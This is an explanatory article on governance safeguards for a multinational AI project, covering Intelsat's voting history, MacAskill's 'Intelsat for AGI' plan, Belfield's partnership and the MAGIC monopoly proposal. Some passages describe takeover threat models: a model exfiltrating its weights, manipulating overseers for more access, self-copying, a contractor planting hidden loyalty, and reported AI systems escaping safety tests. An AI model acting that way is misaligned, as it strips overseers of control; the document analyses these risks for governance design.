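# Governance safeguards for a joint multinational AI project

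## What a joint AI project is and how it could go wrong

A joint AI project is an organisation through which several governments fund, own or oversee the building or running of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. As of December 2026, no such organisation runs a leading model. Private companies, most of them American, build these models, and joint projects exist only in research papers and a few government plans. Their designers usually borrow ideas from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or from Intelsat, which set up the first global communications-satellite network.

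The proposals respond to two worries. One is misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The other is that only one government or company might have artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people are paid for, and whoever developed it first might gain an enormous advantage over everyone else.

Definitions of a joint project vary in how much say the partners must have. The research organisation Forethought, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), counts a project as international only if several governments both sponsor it and "meaningfully" oversee it. The word "meaningfully" matters because a project that nine countries fund but one controls would in practice be a national project. Much of the argument over safeguards concerns how to distinguish such a project from one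 that is actually joint.

### Research, building and running

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers quite different organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four: a shared pool of computers for any large research project, a laboratory for public goods such as medical research and clean energy, a laboratory for AI safety, and a laboratory that trains frontier models. The first three do research, and only the last builds the kind of system that could shift power between states.

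CERN, the International Space Station and the fusion reactor ITER each needed equipment too expensive for universities and for some countries, and rivals managed to share the cost. ITER's seven funders include the United States, China and Russia. Training frontier AI is also very expensive, so the same case for pooling money applies. The comparison is weaker once the project succeeds, because advanced AI might help one country conquer another, which a particle accelerator can't do.

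Running the model is a separate job, and somebody has to decide who may use it and for what. Sastry and colleagues described two arrangements. The project could keep the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computers can run) and let customers in member countries send it requests. Or it could give the weights to licensed bodies in each country, which would require extremely strong security at each one.

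The most ambitious way to run a joint model is for collective defence. The members would keep a frontier model working on their common protection, for instance by strengthening their computer networks against hostile AI. But a model that can find vulnerabilities in the members' networks can also find them in other people's. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it.

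The stakes therefore rise from one job to the next. A safety laboratory without a frontier model has little that anyone would fight over, but a body that runs the world's best model to defend twenty countries has power close to that of an army.

### Why defence is a reason to join forces

The defence argument starts from the concern that a misaligned AI system could act faster than governments and firms could respond. AI systems can copy themselves, as Rendall and colleagues note, so they could come to outnumber people as well as outthink them. A misaligned system could spread copies through the internet, break into critical systems, or persuade people to leave it running. Governments and firms, each with its own intelligence, legal advice and suspicions of the others, would have to share what they knew, agree that the threat was real and decide who should act. Copies of one system could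 act together without such negotiations if they had the same goals. A joint project with its own frontier model and standing authority to use it might reduce some of this delay.

How well copies of a model would cooperate is an assumption, since two copies can be working on opposed tasks. The threat has become less hypothetical, however. The leaders of 21 countries reported in a September 2026 statement that capable AI systems had escaped safety tests, exploited security flaws and got into real-world systems without authorisation. In November the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

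International organisations tend to be slow, and Forethought lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks of a joint project. The project could fall behind competitors or mishandle the AI through incompetence. It would react quickly only if its members let a small executive act without asking them first, which is also how they would lose control of the project.

A second reason to join forces is to prevent harm. Developers in a race have less time for safety work and more reason to skip it. They also disagree about what is safe, so the outcome may depend on whoever is least cautious. Rendall and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the unilateralist's curse. If one project were far ahead, it could slow down at dangerous moments without losing its lead.

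This idea began as a 2024 proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States build a healthy lead and then "cash in" part of it for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use the lead that way, or that China would do nothing while the United States built it. Forethought applies the argument to a coalition, whose members might get further ahead by pooling their money and chips than any one of them could alone. Members would also agree to stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project, which would remove the competition among them. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable.

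Sastry and colleagues suggest that members could build trust by raising their contributions step by step while watching one another. The more a country puts into the shared project, the less likely it is to be hiding another project of the same size. A member with safety worries could withhold its next contribution or ask for a halt.

A lead of this kind will not last. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) on widely accessible hardware, and spies may close the gap sooner. A coalition that leaves out China may also provoke the race it was meant to prevent. A single laboratory may not be the safest arrangement either, since, as Sastry and colleagues concede, several developers trying different approaches to safety may learn faster than one. The argument supports using a joint project to gain time,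 provided its members know what they want to do with that time.

### A power without a check, or a prize

A successful project could become a power that nobody can check. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain how in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026). Any project that builds AGI has to decide how the AI should behave and whose instructions it should follow. The model spec records these decisions, and the project's governing board is the obvious body to have the final say over it. If AGI then sped up AI research so much that superintelligence soon followed, the board's AI might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a competitor. The board would then be a world government in effect, even if its founding treaty didn't call it one.

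This could happen without anyone breaking a rule, but only if AI progress is very fast, lasts a long time and stays inside one organisation. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule out such progress. If progress hits bottlenecks, the project will be one strong organisation among several, and the ordinary checks will still work.

Joint ownership could make an AI project harder to stop from outside. A private company that grew too powerful would still face its own government, which has police and soldiers. A single country's project would face other countries, which could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment. A broad coalition might contain the whole chip supply chain and most of the states able to oppose it. MacAskill and Hadshar accept this drawback but still favour a coalition because its members can check each other. Sastry and colleagues had already warned that a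 CERN for AI could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government might end up with a monopoly.

The other danger is capture, in which one member, company, faction or outsider gains control of the project against the rules the members agreed. Whether extra members make capture less likely depends on how many of them would have to cooperate in it. MacAskill and Hadshar offer a toy model in which each democratic country has a 20% chance of a leader with authoritarian impulses. If a takeover needs the leaders of all four members of a coalition to conspire, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. But if any one member could seize the project alone, the risk comes from the chance that at least one of the four has such a leader, which is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

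Both figures use the same made-up 20% and treat the four countries as independent, although elections in allied democracies may be correlated. The gap between the figures still shows that a coalition protects its members if its rules and hardware make cooperation necessary, and otherwise gives more people a chance to try.

### Who might seize it

Some of the possible captors already appear in work on national projects. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, examined a project under the direct control of the US government and planned for theft of the weights, power grabs from inside, misuse by the developers and escape by the model. A joint project adds the members themselves. Each of these examples is hypothetical:

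- The strongest member: the United States loses a vote on how to use the finished model and runs it for its own armed forces anyway.
- The host state, a country whose territory holds the project's data centres or staff: soldiers occupy the data centres in the week after the project reaches AGI.
- The contracted company: the firm that trains the model for the members gives it a hidden loyalty to the firm's chief executive.
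- The project's own leadership: a director who controls the most capable copies stops taking instructions from the board.
- An outside thief: a rival state's hackers copy the weights and build a more dangerous system from them with no safety work.
- The AI itself: a model still in training sends its weights to computers outside the project, or manipulates its overseers into giving it more access.

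These parties can overlap. In a project under American leadership, the strongest member would probably also be the main host and the home of the contractor, so one government could have three routes to control. A thief differs from the other captors because copying the weights leaves the project intact, and its members may not notice. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help, which supports some kind of government involvement. Voting rules cannot contain an AI that has escaped.

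Designers can use five main kinds of safeguard. Voting rules set how many votes each member has and how large a majority a decision needs. They may weight votes by money, use or population, and may require a supermajority (a share above one half, such as two thirds). Membership rules set who may join and whether the founding members, the states that sign the original agreement, keep rights that later members lack. Withdrawal rights let a dissatisfied member leave and determine whether its money, staff and chips leave too. Physical controls determine who can shut down the data centres or unlock the weights. Split-key control, for example, uses cryptography to keep the weights locked until a set number of key holders agree to unlock them. Transparency measures, such as audits, inspections and protection for staff who report wrongdoing, help members and outsiders find out what the project is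 doing.

### Politics in December 2026

Most of what governments now propose is oversight of AI that others build. An overseer tests models, sets standards and collects accident reports, none of which requires it to hold the weights of a frontier model. Developers may ignore or mislead it. A joint project holds the weights itself, so it also faces the risk of theft and coups. The two can coexist, and an international inspectorate might one day inspect a joint project, but support for oversight isn't evidence that governments would support building AI together.

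The 21-country statement, which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026, proposes oversight of AI. The European Commission also signed it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore among the signatories. They called for mandatory testing before release, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked United Nations members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. The absence of the United States and China matters most because they dominate frontier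 models and computing power, as the Dutch think tank Clingendael noted in *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026).

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind to learn how fast the technology was moving, which suggests that AI companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should also serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. These guardrails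 would not create a shared laboratory. The European Future AI Initiative comes closer to building AI jointly.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, but the summit in Washington brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

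Accounts of their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed to establish such guardrails. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control. The most specific commitment came from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

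Bessent also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. In the same week, the US government tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The government thus already accepts that a lead is a form of defence, and so far it intends to keep that lead without sharing it with other countries.

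## A coalition led by the United States with weighted votes

Some supporters of a joint project would let the United States keep control of most of it. American companies build most of the leading models, so a project without the United States would probably trail them. Its rules would also not bind the country most likely to reach AGI first. In a footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill assumes that such a plan needs American participation to succeed and that Washington would accept no less influence than his plan offers.

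If both assumptions hold, the allies' alternative is an American project in which they have no say, so any limit they can place on the United States is a gain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that a joint project can deliver most of its benefits if the allies have real influence over a few decisions and the United States runs everything else. This would also reduce the delays that people fear from international organisations, because nobody would have to consult nine governments about each purchase.

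In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Hadshar defend a small coalition by comparing how many people different arrangements would represent. If control of AGI moves from one person to a government answerable to 100 million people, the number represented grows 100 million times. Extending control from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion increases the number only about tenfold. This is a good argument against dictatorship, but it doesn't show why the United States needs partners. America is already a democracy of more than 300 million people, and the eight allies in MacAskill's plan would only roughly double the number represented. The case for including them depends on whether they could resist an American government that turned authoritarian.

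MacAskill and Hadshar also favour weighted votes with fixed weights. If each country had one vote, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. If votes were instead allocated by population, a country might multiply its population very quickly after AGI, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot carers, and so outvote everyone else. Fixed weights would prevent this, although they could become badly unrepresentative if populations changed a lot.

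### How Intelsat began

The satellite organisation Intelsat was roughly this kind of coalition. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its early history. The Soviet Union had launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961, but the United States was ahead in communications satellites. In May 1961, President Kennedy promised Congress a moon landing and a global satellite system. Gleason, a US telecommunications official, later told Congress that Intelsat had been a counterweight to Soviet dominance in space technology and had spread the risks of building the network.

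Without Intelsat, a private monopoly would probably have emerged. The telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, told the American regulator in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations, and most of its traffic ran between America and Europe. The US government wanted to reach poorer countries, where it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence, and the armed forces wanted simple ground stations that they could move. Both aims favoured geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on Earth, and the US government got these through Intelsat.

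Congress laid the legal basis in August 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some government influence. Telephone and telegraph carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Two years later, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

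The speed came partly from keeping the negotiations small. American officials left out the United Nations and the developing countries because they expected both to want one vote per country, and because the Soviet Union might have used UN talks to stall. The European governments negotiated as a bloc. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the European bloc.

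### The voting rules of 1964

Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, but the correct figure is probably 61%. The treaty text in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 61.0% for the United States, and the 19 members' shares add up to exactly 100% only with that figure. It also fits the rule for new members. They could together take up to 17% of the votes, with everyone else's share shrinking in proportion. If they took the full 17%, the United States would have kept 83% of its original share. Starting from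 61%, that leaves 50.6%, close to the guaranteed floor of 50.5% that Forethought reports. The United States would have lost its majority if it had started from 60.1%, because its share would have fallen to 49.9%.

Ordinary questions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could decide them alone. But it couldn't hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required other members with at least 8.5 votes. Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches and the terms for new members, needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more.

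Under the treaty, Britain had 8.4 votes, France and West Germany had 6.1 each, and the European members had 30.5 in all. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them. If those three sided with the United States, the Europeans could block an important decision only if Britain, France and West Germany all opposed it. Support from any one of them would have given the American side the 12.5 votes it needed.

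If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the combined total of Canada, Australia and Japan. With their support, the United States could then override a united Europe. The treaty limited this rule to decisions about satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites and the initial global network, so the United States could get the system built but had no permanent way to override the Europeans.

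Europe's protection could also have weakened as more countries joined. If newcomers had taken their full 17%, the United States could have gotten the extra 12.5 votes it needed from them alone. According to Forethought, the members made most decisions unanimously in practice, so the formal rules mattered mainly as an implicit threat.

COMSAT also gave the United States influence over everyday work, because it managed the system as well as casting the American votes. It drew up the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and chose contractors, although the members' committee had to approve contracts above $500,000. The committee could decide how much to pay COMSAT, but it could not appoint another manager because the treaty named the company. In a joint AI project, the equivalent would be an American developer that the project's governing committee could not replace.

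Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The treaty's target for this coverage was late 1967.

### From American control to privatisation

In return for these terms, the United States agreed to negotiate permanent ones. The 1964 treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the US government to call a conference within three months of that report. The Americans kept to this timetable, and talks opened in February 1969. The members had hoped to bring a new agreement into force by January 1970, but it did not take effect until February 1973. Because the interim rules had no expiry date, the American majority continued until then.

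Under the new agreement, no member of Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however heavily its country used the satellites, and the other members shared any excess equally. The text in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981) sets out two ways to pass an important decision: approval by at least four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or by all but three members regardless of their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could keep a proposal below two-thirds on its own, but it needed three other members on its side to block one that all the rest supported. A separate assembly, which considered long-term policy, gave each country one vote. COMSAT also lost its role as manager, after a transition that ended in 1979.

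Intelsat kept a near-monopoly in international satellite communications for over a decade, but competitors gradually appeared. Countries launched domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975) had already explained that a single agency was hard to sustain because, as people learned what satellites could do, one organisation could no longer accommodate all the competing political interests. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic. The Cold War had also ended, and the United States had less reason to support a global system for the sake of its influence in poorer countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

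### How far the comparison goes

Intelsat shows that a dominant country may choose to share control of an important technology. No ally forced the United States to do so, and COMSAT had already raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the interim agreements existed. The United States later gave up its majority, as it had expected to. This is good evidence that a coalition dominated by one country can form and that its terms can improve.

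Intelsat is weaker evidence that such a coalition could restrain a member that wanted to seize control of it. No member could have used Intelsat to conquer the others, and the armed forces built separate satellite systems for their own secret communications. The 1964 treaty required contractors to share their inventions with all the members but exempted anything to do with rockets, which could also carry nuclear weapons, so the United States shared the satellites without sharing the most dangerous technology. This separation would be much harder in an AI project, because the model that writes commercial software may also be able to break into foreign computer networks.

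Forethought accepts that military uses make an AI coalition harder to form, and suggests limiting full technical access to a few close allies. Some allies would have more bargaining power than their predecessors had in 1964. The United States could build communications satellites without its allies then, but it now depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for chips. This may slow negotiations, since countries in a stronger position tend to hold out for more.

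### The terms of "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, Forethought published a detailed proposal by MacAskill based on this history. He imagines that a small group of democracies would first agree among themselves, as the Europeans did in the 1960s, and then negotiate with the United States. Other countries would join later.

There would be nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because of their place in the chip supply chain. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, and the project would divide the equity as follows:

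| Holder | Share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Founding member |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Less than 2% each on average |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Half divided equally among countries, half by population |
| Later investors | 23% | Sold in stages to pay for successive training runs; companies and individuals receive profits but no votes |

A country outside the project would keep its good standing if it did not attack members and got permission before training models above a compute threshold. In return, it would receive limited access to the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would exclude countries not in good standing from AI-related trade.

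Votes would follow equity, and a simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The draft treaty classes these as major:

- which company develops the AGI
- limits on the model spec, for instance to stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
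- whether to give private companies the project's intellectual property and the right to sell products based on it
- whether to reject an applicant that is willing to invest and follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- changes to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

The project would also need a two-thirds vote to adopt its responsible scaling policy, a plan that ties further development to safety precautions.

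In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty omits this condition, which would force the United States to win over five other founding governments. Under a rule about votes alone, the United States could instead look for support among later investors.

The list also differs from the one in the 1964 treaty, which gave Intelsat's members a say in budgets and in each satellite launch. MacAskill's list does not mention budgets or the size and timing of training runs, so the United States could decide these alone, within the limits of the scaling policy. Its allies would have more influence over the AI's purpose and behaviour than over how fast the project built it. That priority is sensible if the main danger is a model loyal to one government, but less so if it is a training run that goes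 ahead too soon.

Like Intelsat, the project would hire companies to do the technical work. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as possible contractors, but the project would own the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, both to attract the companies and to get far enough ahead that it could slow down later. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Shared kill switches and split keys would make it harder for the United States to take over the project once it had AGI.

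The larger training runs are risky because they would bring AGI closer. MacAskill would accept its earlier arrival in exchange for more power to stop and start development. But the acceleration would come first, so if the coalition broke up halfway, its members would have sped up AI development and gained little control over it.

MacAskill calls the proposal work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, and Forethought does not currently plan to continue the research. In Forethought's longer notes to the proposal, he explains that he has become more hesitant about a joint project since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that any burst of progress from AI improving its own software would be fairly mild, and that companies would solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both changes weaken the case for putting AGI development under one organisation.

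### What the United States would gain

A plan that depends on American consent has to offer the United States something it can't easily get alone. Forethought lists money, foreign researchers, secure supplies of chips and a check on abuses at home. American researchers might also be more willing to join a government project and tolerate strict security rules if the project did not serve one president.

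Money looks like the weakest of these attractions. The eight other founders would contribute only 15% of the investment, and American companies have already shown they can raise enormous sums themselves. Chips are a stronger attraction, because the allies could promise to supply the project first during shortages and to keep advanced equipment from countries outside it.

The allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell them to China, close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these steps look unlikely today, but he expects governments to behave differently if they believe that AGI is close and that another country's AGI could leave them powerless. He also argues that a threat need not be very credible if the request is modest, and this one would leave the United States in control of most of the project.

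MacAskill's argument depends on what American leaders believe about AI. If they think it will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, they will mostly compare costs. If they expect superintelligence within a year or two of AGI, they will take foreign threats more seriously and give up more to avoid them. He thinks the second belief makes a joint project more likely, but that American leaders are less likely to hold it. Even leaders who held it might decide that superintelligence was too valuable to share. The plan therefore needs leaders who are worried enough to want allies, but not so ambitious that they would rather act alone.

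### A partnership without votes

An American-led project does not have to give its allies any votes. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a public-private partnership of the US government, allied democracies and leading technology companies. Belfield considered one vote per country, consensus and votes weighted by funding, and concluded that each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. The US government would more probably consult its partners and then decide for itself.

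Belfield compares the partnership to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The American company Lockheed Martin led the work, and countries such as Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway helped pay for it. They joined in three tiers, which differed in how much money they contributed, how much technology they received, whether they could bid for subcontracts and how soon they got access to the aircraft. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs.

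The F-35 programme is probably a better guide than Intelsat to the likely American attitude, since the F-35 is a weapon. But the comparison makes the allies' position look stronger than it would be. A country that buys an F-35 has the aircraft at its own base. Under Belfield's plan, the data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies, so an ally would be paying for access that Washington could cut off.

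Allies without votes could still complain and, if that failed, leave. Belfield thinks the United States would have to keep most of them reasonably content to avoid losing their money, chips and researchers. This informal influence may work well on a fighter programme that lasts for decades and always needs more parts, but it would work less well on an AI project that needed the allies only until it succeeded.

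Belfield also argues that a shared project would frighten rivals less than a national one, because an American leader would struggle to persuade several governments and companies to join a secret surprise attack. However, the leader might not need to persuade them, because the data centres would be on American soil and the United States would make the final decision. Belfield's stronger argument is that partners would have to learn when a large training run was due and what tests the model had passed, and could pass some of this on to reassure a rival.

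Belfield's partnership would grow in stages. The members would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance, then build one large cluster and train one frontier model on it. If that went well, they would invest more and later absorb the remaining private and national projects. Monitoring agreements with rivals would come last. This would let the partners find out whether they worked well together before they gave up their alternatives, whereas MacAskill's founders would have to settle their voting shares and limits on outside training at the start.

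Belfield ranks an allied project above private and national ones for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. Forethought calls the Intelsat plan unusually feasible, but only compared with other international projects. Both can be right, because an American-led coalition can be the most realistic form of joint project and still be less likely than the United States or its companies going ahead alone.

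### Could the allies improve the terms later?

MacAskill and Hadshar want the first agreement to be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Under Forethought's draft treaty, members would have to make permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill goes further and recommends that any major new institution of this kind be reauthorised after a fixed period if it is to continue.

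The allies accepted Intelsat's unequal terms because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The lead did shrink, as France and Germany launched their own communications satellite in 1974, although on an American rocket, and Europe had its own launcher by 1979. The allies' bargaining position would improve with time, so a promise of later talks was valuable to them.

The allies' bargaining power might weaken after AGI, since it would come mainly from chips, skilled people and money. Once the United States had enough chips in its own data centres, it would depend less on foreign factories. AGI could do much of the foreign researchers' work, and income from the finished system could replace the allies' investment. Forethought recognises part of this problem, noting that the United States may be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control if it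 expects its dominance to grow.

Britain and Canada gave research and some of their scientists to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The United States kept them out of its decisions and, after the war, when it already had what it needed from them, denied them access to the bomb, as Belfield notes.

The draft treaty weakens the allies' position by scheduling the talks for after AGI. It also doesn't settle what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the interim terms continued, as Intelsat's did for three years longer than planned, the United States could keep its majority by refusing to agree, since changes to the treaty need two-thirds of the votes. If the treaty lapsed instead, the United States would be in the best position to carry on alone, because half the computing power and probably the main contractor would be on its territory. A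 requirement for fresh authorisation has the same weakness. It works when members can accept the end of an institution, and the allies might have the most to lose.

Supporters of the plan reply that permanent rules would be worse. MacAskill and Hadshar think that designing a good government for a world with superintelligence is too hard now, and that people would do it better later with AI's help. This is a good reason to want new talks, but it doesn't make the United States more likely to offer better terms when they begin. Supporters also reply that even a doubtful promise is better than no agreement. An ally inside the project would at least have a vote on major decisions and a claim to some of the profits, which it would not get from a purely American project.

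The best reply is that the allies should use their bargaining power while they have it. In 1964, the United States wanted to control the early decisions because it cared most about which satellites to build, and it was willing to give up influence later. Early decisions may matter even more with AGI, because they include who builds it and whose instructions it follows. MacAskill's plan requires a two-thirds vote on both from the beginning, which gives the allies more than a conference five years after AGI would. Physical control over some of the chips and keys might preserve part of their leverage until that conference.

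They could also ask for a treaty that sets the reduction in the American share in advance. Intelsat's interim treaty guaranteed a conference and left the size of the reduction for later. An AI treaty could, for example, lower the American share to 40% on a fixed date unless two-thirds of the founders voted to postpone it. The United States could still break such a treaty, but it would have to do so openly. Under the present draft, it could keep its majority simply by failing to agree on anything new.

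## A single global facility with a monopoly

MacAskill's coalition could still license large training runs outside the joint project, but Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, would allow none. They proposed a treaty creating one institution to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban such work everywhere else in the world and share what the institution produced.

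### The case for MAGIC

Many plans for overseeing AI have inspectors test a model after its developer has trained it. Hausenloy and colleagues think this is too late, because a system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training. They think somebody would have to watch every large training run as it happened and be able to stop it, and that this requires putting all such runs in one facility.

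A monopoly could also develop AI more cautiously. The paper predicts that safer kinds of AI will be less capable than today's for the same money, a drawback known as the "safety tax". A company that accepted this drawback would lose customers to one that didn't, but MAGIC would have no competitors. It would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, and try to make them predictable and easier to understand. It would build stronger ones only after proving these safe. If it couldn't, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The paper acknowledges that there was little evidence for safer designs of this kind, so the wait could be long.

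The ban is based on computation because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than data or algorithms. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent out chips, to refuse any training run above a compute threshold. The paper suggests a threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Members would check each other's enforcement, keep a register of chips, and stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. In 2023, the researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a leading model. The ban would mostly not affect narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud.

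Countries that could never build frontier AI themselves would gain some influence over it and a share of the results. The first results would be scientific tools and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Later, if MAGIC judged general-purpose systems safe enough, those systems might automate much of the economy, and members would divide the income. That would be much harder to negotiate, because a larger share for one country would mean less for the others.

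### Strict security, few rules for the people in charge

Under the paper's security plan, the facility's computers would have no internet connection. Staff would work in separate groups and accept monitoring of their private lives, and they could go to prison for revealing secrets. Their contracts would forbid similar work after they left. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

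Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a big organisation can keep a secret. The project kept its secret from the public, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at its Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a close copy.

The paper says almost nothing about who would give the orders. It proposes no board or voting rule, and it doesn't specify who would appoint the director, who would decide that a model was safe, or how a member could leave. It calls for a "mechanism" to share the benefits but offers no formula. It also sets aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban and what laws they would need. Some gaps are reasonable because the paper presents MAGIC as one possible vision, but these make it impossible to judge how easily somebody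 could take over the institution.

The paper's main suggestion about governance is that many countries should join the ban but few should take part in the most sensitive research, because more participants would mean more chances for spies. Most members would therefore give up building advanced AI and depend on a laboratory whose work they couldn't see. Researchers would be chosen based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and international representation.

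MAGIC would also vet its safety research before sharing it, even with members. A technique that gets the same ability from a smaller model, for example, could make the largest models much more powerful. The concern is legitimate, but the laboratory's leaders could use it as an excuse to withhold almost anything.

A follow-up, *Taking control* (2023), would let MAGIC set the compute threshold itself and revise it as algorithms improved. A fixed threshold would soon go out of date, but letting MAGIC revise it means letting MAGIC decide how far its own monopoly extends. MacAskill's draft treaty has the same weakness, because it leaves changes in the threshold to the joint project. It would be safer to have a separate regulator make those changes.

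*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) then provided a draft of the ban itself, borrowing principles from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. In 2024, Miotti and others published *A Narrow Path*, a plan with three phases. Countries would first adopt laws meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. Humanity would wait until the third phase to concentrate on the science needed for very powerful AI under human control.

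This order improves on the original paper, which introduces the laboratory and the ban at the same time. Members would have time to find out whether the institutions worked before they held anything worth seizing. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader suggested that its shared laboratory, GUARD, could win over the industry by selling shares and access to its models. This might help politically, but it would also create investors who profited from the monopoly and wanted it to continue.

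### The nuclear plans of 1946

Hausenloy and colleagues also point to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. That treaty applied to every producer and did not let one trusted factory keep making the gases. The American plan to put nuclear energy under an international monopoly is the closer precedent.

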